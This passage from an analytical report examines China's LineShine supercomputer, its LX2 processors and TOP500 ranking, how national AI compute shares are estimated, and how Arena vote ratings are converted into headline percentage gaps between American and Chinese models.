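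ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine* reports that an LX2 draws 690 watts, which it compares to a GPU's consumption. At that rate, the processors would account for about 31 of the 42 megawatts that LineShine used on HPL. The LX2 is a CPU because it runs an operating system and ordinary programs without another processor directing it, but its power use, fast memory and arithmetic are closer to a GPU's than to an ordinary server CPU's.

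Sources give different sizes for the machine. Papers from the spring give 20,480 nodes, the HPL run used 22,680, and Lockwood inferred 23,552 from a diagram of the network. The figures may differ because the machine grew.

### Who designed and manufactured the LX2

The supercomputing center in Shenzhen has not said who designed or made the LX2. Dongarra (2026) describes the chip in detail in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* but could not identify its manufacturer or manufacturing process.

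Many press reports name Huawei as the designer. The attribution seems to come largely from the consultancy Jon Peddie Research, which published *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* in May and Harold's article in June. Tom's Hardware put "Huawei-designed" in its May headline, but the article allowed for a joint design with the Shenzhen center or a separate state-backed developer. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* also left open whether Huawei had worked alone. The number of outlets that name Huawei is weak evidence, since they may all be relying on one firm.

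There is better circumstantial evidence that Huawei was involved. The project's pilot phase reportedly ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors, and newer Kunpeng chips have SME, as the LX2 does. LineShine's software includes Huawei's mathematics and communication libraries, although the HPL run used open-source alternatives. Huawei probably played a substantial part in the project, but none of this shows that it designed the chip.

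Less is known about where the chips were made. In June, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* called the 7-nanometer process of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, the obvious domestic candidate. It argued that the designers could use neither the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC nor the most advanced lithography machines. Lockwood thinks some of the manufacturing or assembly may have relied on foreign factories.

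The memory could be Chinese too. Lockwood infers from its size and speed that it is HBM2e, an older type of HBM that the Chinese company CXMT may have started shipping in 2025. That timing fits the machine's schedule but does not show who supplied the memory. Harold states that LineShine consists entirely of Chinese parts, but the evidence does not establish this. There is much stronger evidence that the parts are Chinese-designed than that they are Chinese-made.

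### Core counts and peak speeds

Tom's Hardware reported in May that LineShine had 2,451,840 cores. The article's own figures, 40,960 processors with 304 cores each, give 12,451,840, so the reported total was missing its first digit. TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* and TechRadar also printed the wrong figure.

Even a correct core count is a poor guide to speed, because designers use "core" for very different things. The TOP500 lists El Capitan with 11.34 million cores. Each of its chips, AMD's MI300A, contributes 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU *compute units*, which are groups of arithmetic units that share control circuits. Dividing 11.34 million by the 252 per chip gives 45,000 chips, almost the same number as LineShine's 45,360. LineShine is faster on HPL because each of its chips reaches 48 teraflop/s, compared with 40 for the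 MI300A.

The table compares the two machines with two earlier leaders of the TOP500 that also had no GPUs.

| Machine | First led the list | Cores, millions | HPL, petaflop/s | HPL per core, gigaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 2016 | 10.6 | 93 | 9 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 2020 | 7.6 | 442 | 58 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2024 | 11.3 | 1,809 | 160 |
| LineShine (China) | 2026 | 13.8 | 2,198 | 159 |

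TaihuLight has more cores than Fugaku but about a fifth of its speed. TaihuLight's Chinese-designed processor has 256 simple cores and four more to manage them, and each simple core does eight operations per cycle, compared with 128 for an LX2 core. The near tie between El Capitan and LineShine in the last column is a coincidence, since most of El Capitan's "cores" are parts of a GPU.

Fugaku is the closer precedent for LineShine because it uses Arm processors and HBM. *Redefining Computing* (2024) reports that Fugaku topped HPL, HPCG and HPL-AI (the former name of HPL-MxP) in 2020. A machine without GPUs could therefore lead even at low precision at that time, but GPU makers have since devoted much more of their chips to low-precision arithmetic.

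Peak speeds are also hard to compare, because they don't always count the same arithmetic units. AMD rates the MI300A at 61.3 teraflop/s of 64-bit arithmetic on its vector units and 122.6 on its matrix units. El Capitan's listed peak works out to 62.7 teraflop/s per chip, so it evidently leaves out the matrix units, while LineShine's includes them. Counted the same way as LineShine's, El Capitan's peak would be about 5.5 exaflop/s, twice LineShine's. El Capitan would then have reached only 33 percent of its peak on HPL instead of 64, which widens the gap with LineShine's 80 percent. Lockwood suggests that LineShine benefits from not having to copy data between CPUs and GPUs. Such copying can't explain El Capitan's low share, though, because its CPU and GPU cores use the same memory.

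Real programs can fall far below any of these percentages. The *CerebroSim* brain simulation ran at 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 nodes, according to Dongarra. That is about 1 percent of those nodes' 64-bit peak.

### Why low precision helps El Capitan more

Doing most of the work at low precision makes LineShine 3.6 times as fast at solving equations and El Capitan 9.2 times as fast. The difference comes mainly from the matrix units in their chips. LineShine's LX2 doubles its speed each time the length of the numbers halves, from 60.3 teraflop/s at 64 bits to 120.6 at 32 and 241.2 at 16, so going from 64 bits to 16 makes it at most four times as fast. AMD lists El Capitan's MI300A at 122.6 teraflop/s at 64 bits and 980.6 at 16, an eightfold increase.

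Designers can go well beyond a fourfold increase because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a 16-bit number has 11, so one large multiplier takes up about as much room as 23 small ones.

The speedup also depends on how well each program uses the hardware. The following figures, calculated from the benchmark scores and the chips' ratings, account for the whole difference.

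| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak divided by 64-bit matrix peak | 4 | 8 |
| Share of 64-bit matrix peak reached on HPL | 80% | 33% |
| Share of 16-bit peak reached on HPL-MxP | 72% | 38% |
| Resulting speedup | 3.6 | 9.2 |

LineShine's speedup is 4 × 72 ÷ 80 = 3.6, and El Capitan's is 8 × 38 ÷ 33 = 9.2. El Capitan's speedup exceeds eight because it uses its matrix units slightly more efficiently at 16 bits than at 64.

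LineShine's matrix units have 16-bit and 8-bit modes, but these add less speed than a GPU's do. Harold mistakenly took the machine's small speedup as a sign that it has no dedicated low-precision hardware. Lockwood wrote that it has no 8-bit support at all, but Zhang and colleagues list 960 trillion 8-bit operations per second on whole numbers (INT8) for each LX2. Developers mostly use INT8 to run finished models. Lockwood may have meant FP8, the 8-bit format for numbers with a fractional part, which is more useful for training and which none of the papers lists.

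LineShine has a 16-bit peak of about 10.9 exaflop/s, compared with about 44 for El Capitan. This is a much more serious disadvantage for training a large model than its HPL score suggests. Its small amount of HBM adds to the problem, because training has to store a model's weights and a large amount of intermediate data. Zhang and colleagues had to keep most of this in DDR and spread it over many processors.

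### AI training on LineShine

Two published training results allow a more direct judgment. Yutong Lu, LineShine's chief designer, is a coauthor of both papers.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 6.3 billion parameters that reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed versions. Using 40,960 processors and 16-bit numbers, they sustained 1.54 exaflop/s, or 15.7 percent of the theoretical peak. They also report 2.16 exaflop/s, which excludes time spent on communication and reading data. They ran the training loop for 20 steps and averaged the last ten, so the test measured training speed but not whether the machine could keep training for weeks.

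The paper's table also includes results from other machines. On one, 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs trained a language model at 1.42 exaflop/s, nearly LineShine's speed with less than a sixth as many chips. On another, 12,288 of the older A100s reached 2.17 exaflop/s. These comparisons are rough because the models were different and much larger, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap per chip. Still, LineShine's 15.7 percent is far better than the roughly 2 percent in the table's one result for Fugaku's processors.

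A training run of 10^26 operations, within the range of recent frontier models, would take about two years at 1.54 exaflop/s. Better software might shorten this considerably, since rewriting the program for LineShine had already made Zhang and colleagues' training about ten times faster on a single node.

One of their claims needs a correction for the amount of data processed. They report that the full machine reached a certain level of accuracy in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. Each node handled the same amount of data per step, so the full machine, with 20,480 nodes, processed 5,120 times as much per step as the four nodes. After 50 steps, it had processed about fifty times as much data as the four nodes had in 5,000.

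The second paper is a fairer test of the hardware because Zhou and colleagues ran the same software on LineShine and on CNIS, the Chinese machine with GPU-like accelerators. They measured the training speed of an 11.5-billion-parameter model that predicts the forces between atoms, though they trained only a smaller version to completion. The work required 32-bit numbers.

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
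| 32-bit peak, exaflop/s | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Speed reached in training, exaflop/s | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Share of peak | 24% | 36% |
| 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | 9.9 | 21.2 |

LineShine's peak was about two-thirds higher, but it trained only 15 percent faster. CNIS would compare much better on large language models, because developers train them with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and CNIS has more than twice LineShine's peak speed at 16 bits. So even among Chinese machines, the one at the top of the TOP500 is probably not the best for training a large language model.

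### AI chips that have given up 64-bit arithmetic

GPUs are also becoming less alike. Nvidia rates its H100 (2022) at 67 teraflop/s of 64-bit arithmetic on its matrix units, the B200 (2024) at about 40, and the B300 (2025) at little more than 1. But the B300 exceeds 10,000 teraflop/s at four bits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) suggests that Nvidia has reassigned the transistors to lower precisions because AI does not need 64 bits.

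If a company replaced all of LineShine's processors with B300s, the new machine would have about ten times LineShine's peak speed at 16 bits. But its 64-bit peak would be only about 60 petaflop/s, far too low for the top ten of the TOP500. The list is therefore becoming a worse guide to AI computing, even when owners submit their machines.

There is a way to get 64-bit results from such chips. The *Ozaki scheme*, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on low-precision units and adds up the results. Imagine a calculator that can multiply only two-digit numbers. To find 4,321 × 8,765, split the numbers into 43 and 21, and 87 and 65. The four products are

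- 43 × 87 = 3,741, which counts ten thousandfold;
- 43 × 65 = 2,795 and 21 × 87 = 1,827, which count a hundredfold;
- 21 × 65 = 1,365.

Adding them with their place values gives the exact answer, 37,873,565. Unlike the shortcut in HPL-MxP, this method doesn't start with a rough answer and correct it later.

Emulation replaces each large multiplication with many small ones. A 64-bit number has to be split into seven or eight 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two such numbers takes about thirty small multiplications, even after skipping those whose products are too small to affect the result. The method saves time only if the chip does 8-bit arithmetic more than about thirty times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic. The LX2 is only sixteen times as fast at 8 bits, so emulation would slow it down. Emulation could speed up Nvidia's Rubin chips, which the company rates at 33 teraflop/s for ordinary 64-bit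 arithmetic and up to 200 for emulated matrix multiplication.

Emulation speeds up matrix multiplication but doesn't help programs limited by memory speed. It can also lose accuracy, or need more pieces, when a matrix mixes very large and very small numbers. HPL fills its matrix with random numbers of similar size, so it is unusually well suited to emulation.

It is unclear how the TOP500's rules apply to emulation. They bar solving the equations at lower precision and then refining the answer, but an emulated multiplication can be as accurate as an ordinary 64-bit one, and the result would pass HPL's error check. Allowing emulation could move AI machines far up the list without any change to their hardware. Readers can check a surprisingly high score from an AI machine by comparing its measured speed with the 64-bit peak of its chips. A speed above that peak would be a clear sign of emulation.

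### Huawei's AI system against Nvidia's

Huawei sells systems built for AI, which are a better guide to the state of Chinese AI hardware than LineShine. Its CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 cabinets. Nvidia's comparable product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 GPUs in one cabinet. The speeds below are theoretical peaks at 16-bit precision. The power figures are outside analysts' estimates, so the efficiency figures are approximate.

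| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei divided by Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, teraflop/s | 780 | 2,500 | 0.3 |
| Speed per system, petaflop/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| HBM per system, terabytes | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Power per system, kilowatts | 560 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Speed per watt, teraflop/s | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.4 |

Huawei's system is 67 percent faster than Nvidia's even though each Nvidia chip is three times as fast, so an accurate headline could favor either company. Huawei makes up for its slower chips by connecting more than five times as many, which uses more electricity. A company with cheap power and no access to Nvidia's chips may accept the higher power use. But the design also needs a large supply of Huawei's Ascend chips, and a comparison of single systems doesn't account for that.

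Nvidia's advertised speeds can also mislead. The company often quotes 360 petaflop/s for the NVL72 at 16 bits, which assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zero and the chips can skip them. Most training can't use this shortcut, so the table gives half that speed. Both companies have since announced faster successors.

On paper, about 36 CloudMatrix systems would match LineShine's 16-bit peak using roughly 20 megawatts, half of what LineShine used for the HPL benchmark. About 61 of Nvidia's cabinets would match that peak using 9 megawatts.

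## Which machines are missing from the list

The TOP500 lists only machines that someone has chosen to enter. LineShine was already running research programs in the spring of 2026, before it appeared on the list, and some private AI clusters that could probably outperform it have never been entered. The list therefore understates the computing power of both countries, and that of the United States by much more.

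### How a machine gets onto the list

Participation in TOP500 is voluntary. In its guidelines, TOP500 asks entrants for the machine's manufacturer, model, owner, location, year of installation, use, number of processors and memory. It asks for the type of processor only "if necessary" and doesn't ask who made the processor. Meuer and colleagues list the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as LineShine's manufacturer, but this doesn't show where the machine's chips came from.

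The guidelines also exclude HPL programs that emulate 64-bit arithmetic with whole numbers. This rules out the usual form of the Ozaki scheme, so owners of AI machines can't use it to climb the list. A machine must be able to solve a range of scientific problems and stay in service for an extended period. The list's compilers can disqualify a machine built or assembled mainly to rank high.

The TOP500's compilers have modest means of checking entries. They compare different sources, draw a random sample of entries, and ask whoever supplied the details to put them in touch with the site. HPL's error check catches wrong answers, but it can't show how many processors ran the test. In answers reprinted in R&D World's *TOP500 Answers the Most Frequently Asked Questions about the Project* (2015), the project conceded that errors in reported results "are bound to exist". Famous machines get more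 scrutiny. LineShine's users, for example, have published papers that give the same processor count as its entry.

The compilers can therefore remove a dubious machine, but they have no way to add one whose owner keeps quiet.

### China's retreat and return

China first took the top spot in 2010 and then traded it with the United States and Japan, according to Reuters. It also came to have the most systems on the list, almost twice as many as the United States in November 2019, but most of them were fairly small. CDRInfo's figures for each country's share of total performance imply that the average American system was about 2.3 times as fast as the average Chinese one. Many of the Chinese entries were ordinary commercial clusters at internet and telecom companies.

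American sanctions on Chinese supercomputing had begun by then. In 2015 the US government blocked Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then first on the list. In 2019 it put Sugon, a large Chinese supercomputer maker, on its Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American technology. It added seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations in 2021, including the Shenzhen center that now hosts LineShine. The usual explanation for Chinese institutions not publishing scores is that a high score draws attention to a machine's owner and suppliers, so each round of sanctions gave them another reason not to publish. The Chinese government has not confirmed this.

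Accounts of when China stopped submitting disagree. Some say 2019. Reuters says 2023, and TechSpot (2026) says that in 2023 Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems. The disagreement mostly disappears once flagships and ordinary clusters are separated:

- **Flagships** stopped first. The last Chinese result near the top before LineShine was an upgrade of Tianhe-2 in 2018, and the exascale machine that Chinese researchers were using by 2021 never appeared. For these machines, 2019 is about right and TechSpot's date is too late.
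- **Ordinary clusters** continued for longer. Chinese companies were still entering new ones after 2019, but these entries had nearly dried up by 2023.

LineShine's return surprised specialists. Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he had expected such a machine to rank first but had not expected China to submit it and seek recognition. The most likely motive is to advertise Chinese chip design. The only other new Chinese machine since then, China Telecom's cloud platform, fits that motive because it uses processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies, according to *TOP500新增28套超算*. If Chinese owners now submit mainly machines that advertise domestic chips, readers will learn little from the list about the country's other machines, including any that run on imported or smuggled Nvidia hardware.

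### Chinese machines that never appeared

When Germany's JUPITER Booster passed one exaflop/s in November 2025, insideHPC called it the first certified exascale system outside the United States. It specified "certified" because China was known to have several exascale systems that it did not submit.

The best evidence for unlisted machines comes from research papers, which usually include the number of processors used. The clearest case is Sunway TaihuLight's successor, often called OceanLight. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for simulating a quantum circuit on it. The team used 41.9 million cores and reported 1.2 exaflop/s at 32-bit precision. Each processor has 390 cores, so the run used about 107,500 processors. At roughly 14 teraflop/s of 64-bit arithmetic per processor, their combined peak is about 1.5 exaflop/s.

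TaihuLight reached 74 percent of its peak on HPL. If OceanLight matched that percentage, it would score about 1.1 exaflop/s and take fourth place on the current list, between Frontier and Aurora. China's share of the list's total performance would rise from about 11.5 percent to about 16 percent, still far below the American share.

A later paper, *5 ExaFlop/s HPL-MxP Benchmark with Linear Scalability on the 40-Million-Core Sunway Supercomputer* (2023), reports a full-scale result on one of the list's companion tests, so a lack of ability is not what kept the machine off the list. Its score is a little under two-thirds of LineShine's.

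The evidence for other Chinese exascale machines is weaker. Tianhe-3, from the National University of Defense Technology, probably also exceeds one exaflop/s, but less is public about its size. LineShine is a reason to take such evidence seriously, because a research paper had revealed its approximate scale by May, a month before the official result.

The Next Platform notes that an American center, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, also boycotts the list.

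### Private AI clusters

The largest machines missing from the list are commercial. Most companies with large AI clusters don't take part, though Microsoft entered Eagle, a part of its cloud, in 2023, and SoftBank entered CHIE-4.

AI companies have little to gain from entering their machines in the list. Preparing and running HPL can occupy a machine for days, and at a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, one day on 100,000 GPUs is worth $4.8 million. Competitors could also learn something about the size of the cluster from a published result, while customers care about model quality. Some companies couldn't enter their main machines anyway, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no hardware for the 64-bit arithmetic that HPL requires.

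The TOP500's organizers blame this shift toward AI for the list's recent lack of new machines. Only 27 of the 500 systems in the November 2026 edition were new, which TOP500 called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". (*TOP500新增28套超算* counted 28.) The two 2018 editions had 133 and 153 new systems. The fastest newcomer in November 2026, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in twelfth place, and only five newcomers reached the top hundred.

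*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the list's organizers told Network World that growth had moved to "AI factories" and from capability systems to capacity systems. A capability system is built to solve one enormous problem as fast as possible, while a capacity system runs many jobs for many users. Growth figures support this account. The total performance of the listed machines rose by 4.4 percent in six months, whereas the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

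But AI can't be the whole explanation, because turnover was falling before the AI boom. TOP500 (2020) reported record-low turnover in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. Owners also keep their machines longer. The systems that dropped off in the latest update had been listed for an average of 5.4 years. And Chinese companies no longer enter replacements for their old clusters, though they may well have bought new computers, including AI clusters, without telling the TOP500.

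### Would LineShine make the top five?

Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted their systems. *Hyperscalers* are the companies with the largest data centers, which in the United States means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies have not run the ranking's test on their largest machines, but Eagle makes it possible to estimate the results.

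TOP500 lists Eagle with an HPL score of 561.2 petaflop/s and 2,073,600 cores. The list counts each GPU compute unit as a core, so a server with eight H100 GPUs of 132 units each and two 48-core CPUs has 1,152 cores. Eagle therefore has 1,800 such servers and 14,400 H100s, and scored about 39 teraflop/s per H100. At that rate, **about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine's HPL score**.

This assumes that a cluster four times Eagle's size would be equally efficient. It could be, judging by JUPITER Booster, which has about 24,000 of Nvidia's closely related GH200 chips and scored about 42 teraflop/s per chip, slightly more than Eagle.

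The number of chips needed changes a great deal with newer generations. CHIE-4 has about 4,100 B200s and scored 33 teraflop/s per chip. The B300 and Rubin figures below are theoretical peaks, so a real machine using either chip would need more of them than the table shows.

| Nvidia chip | 64-bit speed per chip, teraflop/s | Chips needed to match LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 39 (measured on Eagle) | 56,000 |
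| B200 | 33 (measured on CHIE-4) | 66,000 |
| B300 | 1.3 (peak) | 1.7 million |
| Rubin | 33 (peak, without emulation) | 67,000 |

Because the B300 does so little 64-bit arithmetic, it is not enough to know that a cluster is huge. Several clusters seem to have enough of the right chips, judging by their owners' statements:

- xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 200,000 H100s and H200s by mid-2025. The H200 has the same 64-bit speed as the H100, so the estimate is 7.8 exaflop/s, more than three times LineShine's score.
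- Meta said in 2024 that it was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s, which comes to at least 3.9 exaflop/s.
- Tesla's Cortex had about 67,000 H100s and H200s in 2025, or 2.6 exaflop/s.
- Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was due to receive more than 450,000 GB200s, whose GPUs are B200s. About a seventh of them would be enough.

xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, could be the fifth. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center with the AI capacity of 81,000 H100s has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, which puts Colossus 2 at nearly 1.2 million H100s. In AI work, a B200 or a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the site would have around 460,000 chips. It would score about 15 exaflop/s if they were all B200s but only about 0.6 if they were all B300s. xAI has said that it uses both kinds, and a seventh of the chips would again have to be B200s to beat LineShine.

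None of these owners has shown that its cluster could complete the test. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with the same fault rate per chip would stop about every half hour, but an HPL run that filled its memory would take about an hour and a half. A smaller matrix, with 20 million equations, would shorten the run to 23 minutes, probably at some cost in speed. Meta's cluster could lose more than 40 percent of its estimated speed and still beat LineShine, but Cortex could lose only about 16 percent.

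Goodrich is probably right that LineShine would fall out of the top five if all the large American AI clusters took part. A study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, which Reuters cites, likewise found that Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025. But Goodrich's claim is less certain if taken literally, because xAI and Tesla are not usually considered hyperscalers, and much of Google's and Amazon's capacity is in chips that can't run HPL under the rules. His claim may also become harder to defend as companies replace H100s with B300s, even though their lead in AI computing would grow.

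### How analysts estimate a country's AI compute

HPL scores don't help much in adding up a country's AI compute, so analysts count chips instead. No government publishes a complete inventory, so analysts have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence to estimate the total.

**Sales.** Dividing a chip maker's reported revenue by an estimated average price gives the number of chips sold. If a company sold $30 billion of chips at about $30,000 each, it sold about a million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' work. Assigning the chips to owners takes another step. According to Epoch AI, the top hyperscalers accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, and their capital spending helps to divide this half among them.

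Sales figures overstate working capacity because chips take months to install. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. It estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its electrical power requires a good guess about which chips it uses. Epoch AI explains that an AI data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. It reports that OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from about 0.2 two years earlier. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or 1,400 with the rest of the data center included, so 1.9 gigawatts could support about 1.4 million of them. If the chips were GB200s, at 1,200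 watts each before that overhead, there would be only about 800,000, but they would do the AI work of nearly 2 million H100s.

Satellite images give a rough idea of how much power a data center uses, because they show its cooling equipment and nearly all the electricity that enters leaves as heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines this method with company disclosures and data on chip availability for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is 170 megawatts for the computing equipment and capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

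Counts of known sites are more complete for the United States than for China, where fewer owners disclose their plans. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters, told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

Customs data show where chips went, and comparing two countries' records can expose shipments that one of them missed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

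Finally, analysts convert the different chips to a common unit, usually the *H100-equivalent*. Epoch AI divides a chip's highest advertised 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This leaves out memory, networking and software, and Epoch AI warns that a chip's usefulness depends on the task. The choice of 8-bit speed also changes the result. LineShine equals 56,000 H100s on HPL, about 22,000 by Epoch AI's conversion, and about 11,000 by peak 16-bit speed. By Epoch AI's measure, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has almost four times LineShine's capacity, but it does not appear on the TOP500.

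### American and Chinese shares

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This estimate, from October 2026, is the newest by location.

Estimating compute by owner gives similar figures for the United States but a lower one for China. Epoch AI found that the five American hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies together at just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Google had about a quarter of the world total.

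The 72 and 71 percent figures are close by coincidence. The 72 percent figure covers all chips on American soil, whoever owns them. The 71 percent figure covers chips owned by five American companies anywhere in the world, and leaves out other American owners, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. All American companies together must therefore own more than 71 percent.

Smuggling may explain much of the difference between the two figures for China, because the 5 percent excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. If companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, adding the median estimate would raise China's share by owner from 5 percent to more than 8 percent, while the low estimate would raise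 it to about 6.5 percent and the high one to about 13 percent. The ownership data also miss chips from smaller Chinese makers, because they cover only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

| Chips counted by | United States | China | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | about 10% | shipments missing from trade records |
| Owner | more than 71% | just over 5% | smuggled chips, which it excludes |
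| Owner, with smuggled chips added | more than 71%, or slightly less | 6.5–13% | size of the smuggling trade |
| User | unknown | unknown | private rental contracts |

By even the highest of these figures, China has less than a fifth of the American share. China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

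Counting by user would best show what a country's developers can build, but it is the hardest count to make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Chinese companies rent too, and Epoch AI explains that US export controls generally allow them to use chips in foreign data centers, with restrictions on the customer and the use. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used chips in Thailand. Such chips are included in another country's total when counted by location, and usually when counted by owner, so China's share by user is probably higher than either count suggests. The American share by user is probably lower than its share by owner, because American cloud companies serve customers worldwide.

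## Gaps stated in percent: votes and averaged scores

Percentages in headlines about AI models are harder to interpret than a country's share of the world's AI chips, because analysts can count chips. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put China 6 percent behind in June. The 2.7 percent comes from votes on pairs of answers, and the 6 percent comes from test scores. Neither figure means that Chinese models can do 97 or 94 percent of what American models can.

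### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena bases its ratings on votes by visitors, who choose between two anonymous answers or call a tie. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its general text ranking.

Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If model A is rated R(A) and model B is rated R(B), A's expected share of the votes against B is

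1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)),

with a tie counted as half a vote for each. Arena's software looks for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable.

Suppose A wins 60 percent of its votes against B, and B wins 60 percent against C. A 60 percent share corresponds to a lead of 70 points, so A's rating is about 141 points above C's. The formula then predicts that A would win 69 percent of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for this inference: voters who prefer A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, common opponents must link all the models, and the votes must be a fair sample. Real preferences don't always meet the first condition. A model might beat another on programming questions and lose to it on poetry, in which case their ratings depend on what visitors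 ask.

Voters also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. *Style control* adds terms for length and formatting to the calculation, so a model gets less credit for wins that these features explain. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of the same kind for each bias. These corrections only work for biases that someone has noticed and can measure.

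Chance also affects the ratings. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 20 points, and after 10,000 votes, roughly 7. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each rating. A small lead also makes little practical difference. On November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 7 points ahead of the second-placed model, which corresponds to winning 51 percent of the votes between the two.

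### The AI Index's 2.7 percent

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point difference by the lower rating and got 2.7 percent. Under Arena's formula, the same difference gives Claude an expected 55.6 percent of the votes and Dola-Seed 44.4 percent. That is a modest lead, but readers can't work out its size from the 2.7 percent figure alone.

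The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any prediction. The two models would then have 503 and 464, and the same 39-point gap would be 8.4 percent. Temperatures have the same problem. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a gap of 36 percent.

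The table applies both calculations to four pairs of models.

| Leader and other model | Date | Gap, points | Percent of lower rating | Percent after subtracting 1,000 | Leader's expected vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (US), DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Feb 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US), Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (China) | Mar 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4, Vicuna-13B (both US) | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | about 120% | 73.1% |
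| Gemini 4 Carbon, Granite 4.1 8B (both US) | Nov 2026 | 222 | 17.0% | 73% | 78.2% |

Granite 4.1 8B is a small model that runs on a good laptop, yet it is only 17 percent behind the leader. On this scale almost any gap looks small. Subtracting 1,000 from the scores changes the order of the last two rows but not the vote shares.

The first two rows are also hard to reconcile with the statement that the gap has "effectively closed". On Arena, the American lead had narrowed sharply to 5 points by February 2025, but it was 39 points thirteen months later.

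The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in test scores, so subtracting 2.7 percent from them is meaningless. Stanford HAI gives the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one as 3.3 percent in its summary and 3.4 percent in the main text, apparently because it divided the same 49 points by the higher rating in one place and by the lower in the other.

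### What voters can judge

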